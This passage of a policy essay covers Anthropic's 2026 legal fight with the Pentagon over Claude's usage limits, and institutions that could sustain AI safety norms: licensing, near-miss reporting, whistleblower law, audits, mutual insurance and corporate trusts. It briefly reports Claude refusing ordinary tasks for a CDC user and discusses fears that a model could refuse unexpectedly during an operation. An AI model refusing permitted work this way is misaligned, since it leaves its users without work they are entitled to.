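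Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not contest this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the company had received no proper notice or chance to respond, but she stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another supplier.

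The appeals court had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that FASCSA covers even suppliers with good motives. In his view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, though RedState quotes him as having no reason to doubt that it did so "with noble intentions".

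Katsas found the Pentagon's worry reasonable because Claude had previously refused tasks for government users, and because of the argument over the overseas operation. One refusal was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and according to Lin nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the fix. This refusal is weak evidence about a model built for the military. But judges usually defer heavily to a government on national security, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour for that reason.

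Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as section 3252. The text gives her some support, since "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. The majority replied in effect that Congress had written "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and had attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

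The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The majority thought he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin thought he had punished it for refusing in public. They disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin was judging a ban that covered agencies with no military role and private business unrelated to defence, which looks much more like punishment than a decision about what the Pentagon buys. But the narrower exclusion under FASCSA came from the same quarrel in the same week, so it is hard to believe that Hegseth's anger influenced only one of them.

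Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

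Anthropic has the stronger argument on that point. Every frontier developer, including OpenAI with its safety filters, trains its models to refuse some requests and so manipulates its product as the majority uses the term. The Secretary would still have to find that the risk was serious and that no milder measure would do, but the majority did not require much to support either finding. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the rulings it left in place.

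### What the refusal cost and what it changed

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April 2026. The wider ban was a far greater financial threat. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model.

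Lin blocked most of the measures within a month, so they never had their full effect. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic still estimates its lost business in the billions, but no court has tested that estimate. Anthropic still grew and went public, listing on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share and closing that day at $97.17. The next day Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

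Anthropic's conduct therefore met its part of the fourth premise. The company kept refusing after threats, a presidential order and a defeat in court. But in the same week of February that it refused the government, it gave up its pledge to pause dangerous training, so Anthropic found it easier to resist a hostile government than pressure from competitors. One reason may be that customers and staff could see the refusal and admire it. Another is that the two limits blocked very little of what Anthropic could sell.

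Anthropic's competitors did not join its refusal, so the norm was not shared in the way the premise requires. The Pentagon had a replacement by the evening of 27 February. It did not lose Claude immediately either, since according to Freedom Bunker it used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Civilian officials and some intelligence agencies also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, because they wanted it badly enough to overlook the dispute.

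It is unknown whether the refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic gave up the contract over uses that nobody was planning, but it is then hard to explain why the Pentagon was unwilling to put the promise in the contract. The refusal probably had some indirect effect, since OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish and then tighten its limits if Anthropic had quietly agreed.

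The dispute also produced a ruling that makes future refusals riskier. An article in the National Law Review points out that FASCSA was associated with hostile or compromised suppliers, and that the government may now be able to use it against American companies whose restrictions get in its way. A smaller developer without Anthropic's lawyers and revenue could reasonably conclude that such a norm is too risky to adopt.

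### Who should decide what the military does with AI

Trump and Hegseth put their case angrily, but there is a serious argument underneath it, which many people who dislike both men would accept:

1. Decisions about war and national security should belong to people whom voters can remove.
2. Congress and the courts already determine what the military may lawfully do.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
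4. Commanders can't depend on a tool if its supplier may disagree with them about how to use it.

It follows that a company that sells AI to the military should allow every lawful use, and that the government may exclude a company that refuses.

No one in this dispute challenged the principle of elected control. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The principle is also a reason to worry about developers' norms in general. Anthropic's limits happen to be popular, but another company could refuse to help defend an ally because its founder opposed the war, and voters would have no way to remove the founder. This argument is much weaker in countries such as China, where voters can't remove the government either.

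The claim about the law is weaker. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In surveillance, agencies have bought location data and other records about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine them into a picture of someone's life. "All lawful uses" therefore includes uses that Congress never considered, and some that the Pentagon has in effect approved for itself. A government can reply that Congress should close these gaps. That is right in principle, but it gives no protection in the years before Congress acts.

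Whether Anthropic was claiming a share in military decisions depends on how one interprets its offer to make exceptions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call for permission if it needed to cross one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a general it would sound like having to ask a company's permission in the middle of an attack. A fixed limit, known in advance, would have interfered less with the chain of command than a negotiable one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

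The government's strongest argument is that commanders need reliable tools. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic answered that the two limits were only contractual, that it had no technical means of enforcing them, and that the Pentagon tested each model before using it. This addresses the fear that Anthropic would deliberately interfere, but not the fear that the model would refuse unexpectedly, because the training that shapes Claude's judgement also shapes the version the military uses. But all such models are unpredictable. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, which would be an equally good reason to exclude OpenAI.

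Anthropic's simplest reply is that a supplier may decline. Elected officials decide what the state does, but that has never obliged every citizen or company to help. American anaesthesiologists, for example, may refuse to assist at lawful executions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left the government free to do anything the law allowed.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier on which missions depend can't reserve control over lawful uses. His argument has some merit, because Anthropic wanted to keep its Pentagon contract with its limits attached. By then contractors had built Claude into their systems, so removing it would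 be slow and costly. A company that wants to be free to refuse should say so before the military depends on it.

But Thayer's argument justifies only part of what the government did. It clearly supports the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude. It also supports a fair case for keeping Claude out of Pentagon contractors' military work, which is roughly what the appeals court upheld. It doesn't justify forbidding those contractors to use Claude in their civilian business, or telling agencies with no military role to drop it. And if the government could use the Defense Production Act to take Claude without its restrictions, the developer could not refuse.

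The right to decline also becomes harder to defend as the number of suppliers falls. If fifty companies could build a frontier model, the Pentagon would respond to one refusal by going to another supplier. But if only three could, and all three refused, their executives would have a veto over national policy. A norm would be effective in exactly that situation, so anyone who wants developers' norms to restrain a government has to accept that they would sometimes restrain an elected one. The objection is much weaker when companies refuse because their product doesn't work reliably, as Anthropic said of autonomous weapons, than when they refuse because they think the policy is wrong.

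### When companies write the rules

Companies can also capture the government. On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

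The accord suits both sides. The companies can point to it when somebody proposes a law, and the president can say he has acted on AI without the regulation he has promised to avoid. The outside auditor could make a real difference if it is independent, but a company that picks and pays its own auditor will have the same hold over it that Enron had over Arthur Andersen. An informal arrangement also exposes the companies to political pressure, because a president who supervises them without a statute has no legal limits on what he may ask in return for approval.

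Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law is a harder case. The company showed it privately to people in politics, the text leaked, and Wiblin then criticised it in detail. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Secretary of Commerce personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause it, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it, so stopping a model for a year would take nine successful cases.

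The draft's requirement that a danger be "present or impending" is probably its most serious defect. Wiblin points out that a believable 10% chance of human extinction within a year might not meet that test. By the time a danger clearly met it, it might be too late for a court to do much.

The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or accident reports. That would undo most of the California, New York and Illinois laws, including their requirements for safety frameworks, which grew partly out of Anthropic's scaling policy. The draft also says states would lose the power to halt a dangerous model, but the drafters did not connect that clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, although Wiblin thinks they meant to.

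Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but described it as a communication problem. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the clauses about the states to let them set standards for evaluators and regulate the switches that shut models down. Wiblin's reading is that these changes would still not let a state stop a company from training a model.

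The draft isn't simple self-interest, because a company that wanted no regulation would hardly have proposed a power to stop its own training. Anthropic also had good reason in 2026 to fear giving federal officials broad discretion. Wiblin accepts that some officials would have used such a power to extract political concessions from the company while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. The draft's high standard of proof and the judge's freedom to disagree with the regulator look very much like a response to what Hegseth had done with a vaguer law.

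Fear of hostile officials is, if anything, a reason for the states to keep their powers, since a president who wanted to protect a favoured company could tell the Secretary of Commerce to do nothing. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. They would have to meet the same standard of proof, so Anthropic would keep its protection against arbitrary orders, and a reckless competitor could no longer escape enforcement by staying on good terms with the White House.

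## Institutions that make a norm last

AI companies have restrained themselves mostly when an accident had just frightened them, or when customers and staff were watching. But people forget accidents, staff who care about safety leave, and a new chief executive may feel no duty to keep a predecessor's promises. Other occupations have built institutions that keep enforcing a norm through such changes, and reformers have proposed versions of most of them for AI.

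### Licences and the power to expel

A person expelled from a computing society can keep the same job. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes to change this by requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board would first decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model surely would, but collecting the data might not. Applicants would need to complete standardised training and show that they were competent.

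The board and professional associations would then write detailed technical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. Anyone could report an engineer to the board, which could fine, suspend or expel her. Victims could also sue individual engineers for malpractice.

A licence would help reduce the replacement effect inside a company. If a manager tells an engineer to skip a required test, she can answer that she would lose her right to work. The manager can't easily ask a colleague to skip it instead, because the colleague would lose that right too.

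The anaesthesiologists' board shows that threatening to revoke a doctor's certificate can work, because most hospitals require it. By contrast, Sharma describes the state medical boards that handle ordinary discipline as short of money and tolerant of poor care. She wants the government to fund the AI board properly, and suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce its standards.

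Her proposal leaves out much of what frontier developers do because, like medical licensing, it would exempt laboratory research that produces nothing for the public. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and employees at OpenAI and Anthropic worry most about models their companies have not released. Licensing would address these dangers only if it covered anyone who trains a sufficiently powerful model, whether or not they sell it.

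Critics say licensing protects people who already have a licence. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that practitioners often control the boards and keep newcomers out. But she argues that licences can be worth having despite this where customers can't judge the quality of the work, and she would give non-practitioners half the board seats.

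The other half would still be a problem in AI, because most people who understand frontier models work for a handful of companies. Those companies could also afford a year's training for every engineer, while a start-up with ten employees might not survive it. Requiring licences only for very large training runs would exempt most start-ups, but not the few that hope to compete with the leaders.

Licensing boards also have no authority abroad, so an American board could not discipline an engineer at DeepSeek, and American companies might move their riskiest work overseas. Congress could require a licensed engineer to sign for every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, much as the EU kept out electronics with lead solder. This requirement would not stop anyone from downloading a model whose weights are public.

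A licence also gives the government a new way to pressure professionals. The Nazi state used its control over who could practise to drive Jewish doctors out of German medicine. If AI engineers had needed federal licences in February 2026, Hegseth could have threatened the licences of Anthropic's engineers as well as the company's contracts. Fixed terms for licensing board members and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this danger.

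### How pilots report their own mistakes

Expelling people does little about honest mistakes, and it gives everyone a reason to hide them. Aviation has the best-known answer. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that during the investigation, industry and government agreed that the country needed a way to report near misses.

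The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started one in 1975. But pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works:

1. A pilot who has made or seen a mistake writes an account and sends it to NASA. Her name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
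2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names included. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA promptly.
3. An analyst can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report. It publishes its findings for the FAA, the industry and the public.
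5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she reported within ten days, and the strip proves that she did. She loses this protection if she broke the rules deliberately, committed a crime, had an accident, showed that she was not competent to fly, or had another violation in the previous five years.

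NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received over 2 million reports since 1976, and according to the FAA, NASA has never breached their confidentiality. The system has also issued more than 6,000 safety alerts. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, the system's director said pilots trusted it partly because the law named NASA as the recipient of the reports, rather than an unspecified third party.

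These figures show that pilots use the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented, since flying also became safer for many other reasons. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a hazard is. The system is cheap to run and may be underfunded. When InvestigateWest examined it, its funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but they could fully process only 20% of them.

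A similar system for AI could let developers learn from failures at other companies. Staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have recognised some of the failures in OpenAI's tests. The system would help much less with dangers that everyone already knows about. NASA's own engineers, for example, got used to eroded O-rings while the agency was running the pilots' system.

The FAA's waiver would also need to change, because AI researchers mostly fear their employers, whereas pilots fear the regulator. The companies would have to promise not to punish anyone who reported. Hiding a reporter's name would be harder among the thirty people who worked on a training run than among hundreds of thousands of pilots.

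### Whistleblower law

The pilots' system deals with accidental violations, so it would not protect an engineer who reports that her managers knowingly cut a test short. She needs a law against retaliation. In the United States, most such laws for private companies cover only reports of illegal conduct, and cutting a test short may be legal. Congress has made exceptions for some industries, including nuclear power in 1978.

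| | California | Bill in Congress | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work |
| What they can report | Breaches of the state's frontier AI law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
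| Who can receive the report | Certain managers and colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The company, federal officials, Congress | The company, public authorities and sometimes the public |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January | Not passed | In force for the AI Act since August |

California's law, SB 53, defines danger the most narrowly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who expects a model to kill ten people may therefore have no protection unless she can point to a broken law. SB 53 does require the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update them on what happens to their reports.

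The bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect a much wider range of warnings. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. According to an unofficial summary, Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive double her lost pay. She could not sign these rights away, even in an exit agreement like the ones OpenAI used.

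Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also filed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December. Any bill that has not passed before a new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have majorities in both houses of that Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

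The EU's rules favor employees more in court. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. This matters because companies can nearly always give another reason. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

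EU whistleblower law protects workers only when they report breaches of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one can be a breach. A researcher fired in San Francisco for writing to European officials probably could not get her job back through a European court. DeepMind's staff in London are outside the EU, but since the 1990s British law has protected workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

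None of these laws does much to protect the conversations that a shared norm depends on. Researchers need to learn what rival companies are doing, and the three whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been talking to outside safety groups. California's law does not list such groups among the people who can receive a report. Legislators have reason to be careful, because a general right to tell competitors about unreleased models would also protect people selling secrets. They could instead name a few outside bodies to receive reports, as aviation law named NASA.

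### What outside inspectors need

Whistleblowers can report only what they happen to see, but inspectors can look for problems if they have access to the right records, the freedom to publish what they find, and funding the company can't withdraw.

Inspectors' access is of little use if the company chooses what they see. Suppose a developer carries out 30 training runs in a year and breaks its own rules in three. An inspector who picks five runs at random has a 43% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the company picks the five, the chance may be zero. Inspectors also need to talk to staff without managers present. And they need to check how a model behaved as well as whether the company filled in its forms, since certifying management practices did little to improve the chemical industry.

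The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can keep its grades secret because it has other ways to put pressure on a plant. An AI evaluator's private report usually goes only to the company it evaluated, which would prefer to ignore it. Until a regulator can act on such reports, the right to publish them is the evaluator's main source of influence. That right can exclude trade secrets, as long as someone other than the company can judge whether a passage contains one.

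The company being inspected also must not control the inspectors' funding. Compulsory fees pay for the inspection of American auditors, so an accounting firm can't punish a tough inspector by hiring a gentler one. AI evaluation could work the same way if every large developer paid a fee into one fund that assigned and paid the evaluators.

Congress has considered a less independent arrangement. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. Fines for breaking the rules could reach $1 million a day. Over a full year, that is less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, so an executive might reasonably prefer the fine to a long delay. Two audits a year are also few for companies that release important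 models every few months.

The federal government already tests some models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it early access since 2024, and *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026. All these agreements are voluntary. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, which reports that the draft act would authorise it and allow it $100 million a year for three years.

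Publicly funded inspectors would not depend on the companies for money, but they would be exposed to political pressure. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month. Inspectors who work for that department may find it hard to convince people that the president's opinion of a company doesn't affect their findings. A fund with its own income from fees and directors on fixed terms would be less exposed to such pressure.

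### An insurer that the developers own

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to accept inspection. In a mutual insurer, the customers own the company and share its losses. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, founded in 1980 after the Three Mile Island accident, is a mutual insurer for American nuclear utilities. If one utility's plant has an accident, the others help pay, so they want to know how that plant is run, and the insurer can charge the utility more if it is careless.

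In the earlier worked example, a company with an ethos of e = 0.5 goes fast whatever its rival does. If its insurer added 1.6 to the premium of any company that went fast, the total penalty would be 2.1, and the company would do better by being careful, even against a fast rival. But if the insurer caught only half of the companies that went fast, it would need to add 3.2 to their premiums, which is more than a careful company earns. Insurance therefore depends on good inspection and can't replace it.

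Sharing losses can also make companies less careful. If six developers split every claim equally, and one causes $6 billion of damage, it pays only $1 billion. Charging riskier members higher premiums can correct this, but insurers normally base such premiums on past losses. A mutual insurer for AI would have almost no past catastrophes to study and only a few members to spread the cost over. Its members could easily use similar methods and suffer the same failure at once.

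A shared industry fund could not pay for the worst AI disasters. The fund behind American nuclear plants can raise roughly $16 billion, and federal law limits the industry's liability to about that amount, so victims depend on Congress for anything beyond it. A similar limit for AI would weaken companies' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

Frontier developers have no mutual insurer so far. Membership in one would probably have to be compulsory, as contributions to the nuclear fund are, because companies this rich can pay ordinary claims themselves and the most careless would have the most reason to stay out. The insurer would be most useful for medium-sized accidents, such as agents damaging other companies' systems, which happen often enough to price and cost enough to concern a board of directors.

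### Trusts, foundations and public shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to protect their missions through their corporate structure. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it announced a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust is meant to prevent investors from replacing the board when caution costs them money.

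Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees can also protect the mission only as they understand it. They were in place when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. They may have agreed with the company that it was pointless for one developer to pause alone, but they have not publicly shown that they would overrule the company on safety.

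OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a business that the non-profit's board controlled. After a 2025 restructuring, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the business and kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. Under conditions agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, those directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee at the Foundation can stop a release. At first, however, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were meant to oversee.

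OpenAI's history is the best evidence of how well such rights work in practice. In 2023 the non-profit's board had undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman, but it reversed its decision within days after the staff revolted. A board that wants to use its power over a popular chief executive needs to explain its reasons to the staff, and probably needs the support of some staff beforehand.

A foundation can keep control of a company that sells shares to the public. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has held most of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, for decades while other investors trade its shares. But in 2025 the foundation used that control to replace most of the independent directors, because it thought the company was responding too slowly to competition. A foundation can use its control to speed a company up just as easily as to restrain it. The OpenAI Foundation would have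 a financial reason to speed OpenAI up, since most of its wealth is in the company.

Going public changes a company's incentives, and some of the changes favour caution. The company's shares may fall the same day if it delays a release, but it risks a fraud case if it misleads investors about its safety practices. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law passed after Enron collapsed, also protects employees who report such fraud. Anthropic's staff have had this protection since the company listed in November, and it may help some of them more than SB 53 does.

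Delaware law also makes it easier to sue a public-benefit corporation once it is listed. Shareholders of a private one must together own at least 2% of it to sue the directors for neglecting the balance between profit and purpose, but after listing, shares worth $2 million are enough. That lets a small group of worried investors take Anthropic to court, though the law gives directors a lot of freedom in how they balance the two.

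### The antitrust limit

Rival developers who agree to hold back risk violating US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that engineers who bid too low would do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, calling this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US antitrust law (quoted in O'Keefe 2021, *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*). The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods would amount to repealing the act.

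As O'Keefe points out, people make much the same argument for agreements not to race in AI.

Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including price-fixing and most boycotts. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. O'Keefe looked for a way to get a safety agreement into this second group. From the 1978 ruling and later cases he drew three conditions that a rule would have to meet:

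- A professional body issues it.
- It does not directly affect prices or the amount sold.
- It corrects a failure in the market, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying.

A rule against building unsafe AI, in a professional code for AI engineers, could plausibly meet all three. O'Keefe claims only that a lawyer could reasonably argue that the rule of reason applies, not that the agreement would be upheld under it.

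Under the third condition, only benefits to customers count, so engineers could defend a rule against selling models with hidden defects more easily than a rule against models that serve their buyers perfectly but endanger other people. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would have difficulty meeting the second condition, because companies would be agreeing directly on how good their products could be.

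O'Keefe thinks the best hope for such a rule is a comparison with medical ethics. In 1983 an appeals court held that the trial court had to weigh the American Medical Association's ban on working with chiropractors fully, because the doctors said they were protecting patients from unscientific treatment. The association still lost the case in 1987, after that weighing.

A private pact that keeps better products off the market for safety's sake can look very similar to a cartel, but companies have legally safer options. Each can announce its own policy, even one that depends on what its rivals do, as long as they have not secretly agreed on it. They can also lobby together for a law, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did when they asked for government help. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law or impose the limits itself, though either would take longer than a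 deal between chief executives.

### When a profession closes ranks

Professions have often presented their own interests as the public's. Besides the engineers' ban on price competition, O'Keefe describes dentists in Indiana who agreed not to send X-rays to insurers checking whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said they were protecting the quality of care, and they may have believed it, since people easily persuade themselves that protecting their income is also good for their clients.

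A serious objection to a stronger professional ethos in AI is that a tight group learns to trust its own members and to distrust critics who lack its expertise. One legal scholar whom Sharma quotes says the public often finds professional discipline "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". Safety researchers at AI companies and at the organisations that evaluate them also form a small community. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year, or whose friends already work there, has a reason to be lenient.

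A closed profession may also neglect risks to people outside it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts who was most vulnerable to 24 kinds of risk and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers, governments and other governance bodies. If they are right, a body that listened only to developers would leave out the people most vulnerable to the risks.

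But peer pressure needs some privacy. Nuclear executives might have been far less frank with one another if journalists had been present. The pilots' reporting system balances frankness with public scrutiny well, because it publishes mistakes without naming the people who made them. An AI safety body could do the same, and also publish how many complaints it received, how many it upheld and what it did about them. Members from outside the profession would help if they had enough staff and technical advice to disagree with the experts.

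### The earlier cases compared

The table scores earlier cases on five features, with 1 for yes, ½ for partly and 0 for no:

- Exclusion: somebody could stop a violator from practising or operating.
- Reporting: people had legal protection if they reported a problem.
- Inspection: somebody independent checked what members did.
- Shared losses: one member's failure cost the others.
- Independence: the body responsible for the norm did not need the goodwill of those who wanted it broken.

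These scores are judgements made by someone who already knew how each case ended, and weighting them equally is arbitrary. German doctors, for example, score 1 for exclusion, although the state used that power to destroy the norm. Despite these limits, independence best separates the norms that mostly held, which all had at least some, from those that gave way, which had none.

| Case | Exclusion | Reporting | Inspection | Shared losses | Independence | Total | What happened |
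|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after 1979 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ | Mostly held, with serious lapses |
| Recombinant DNA from 1974 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 2 | Held, under little pressure |
| Anaesthesiologists and executions from 2010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Mostly held, but executions continued |
| AI developers in December 2026 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1½ | Promises weakened, with short pauses after accidents |
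| Auditing before 2002 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | Gave way to clients |
| German medicine in 1933 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Gave way to the state |
| Chemicals, 1989 to 2004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | Failed on pollution, did better on accidents |
| Psychologists and interrogations in 2005 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | Gave way to the Pentagon |
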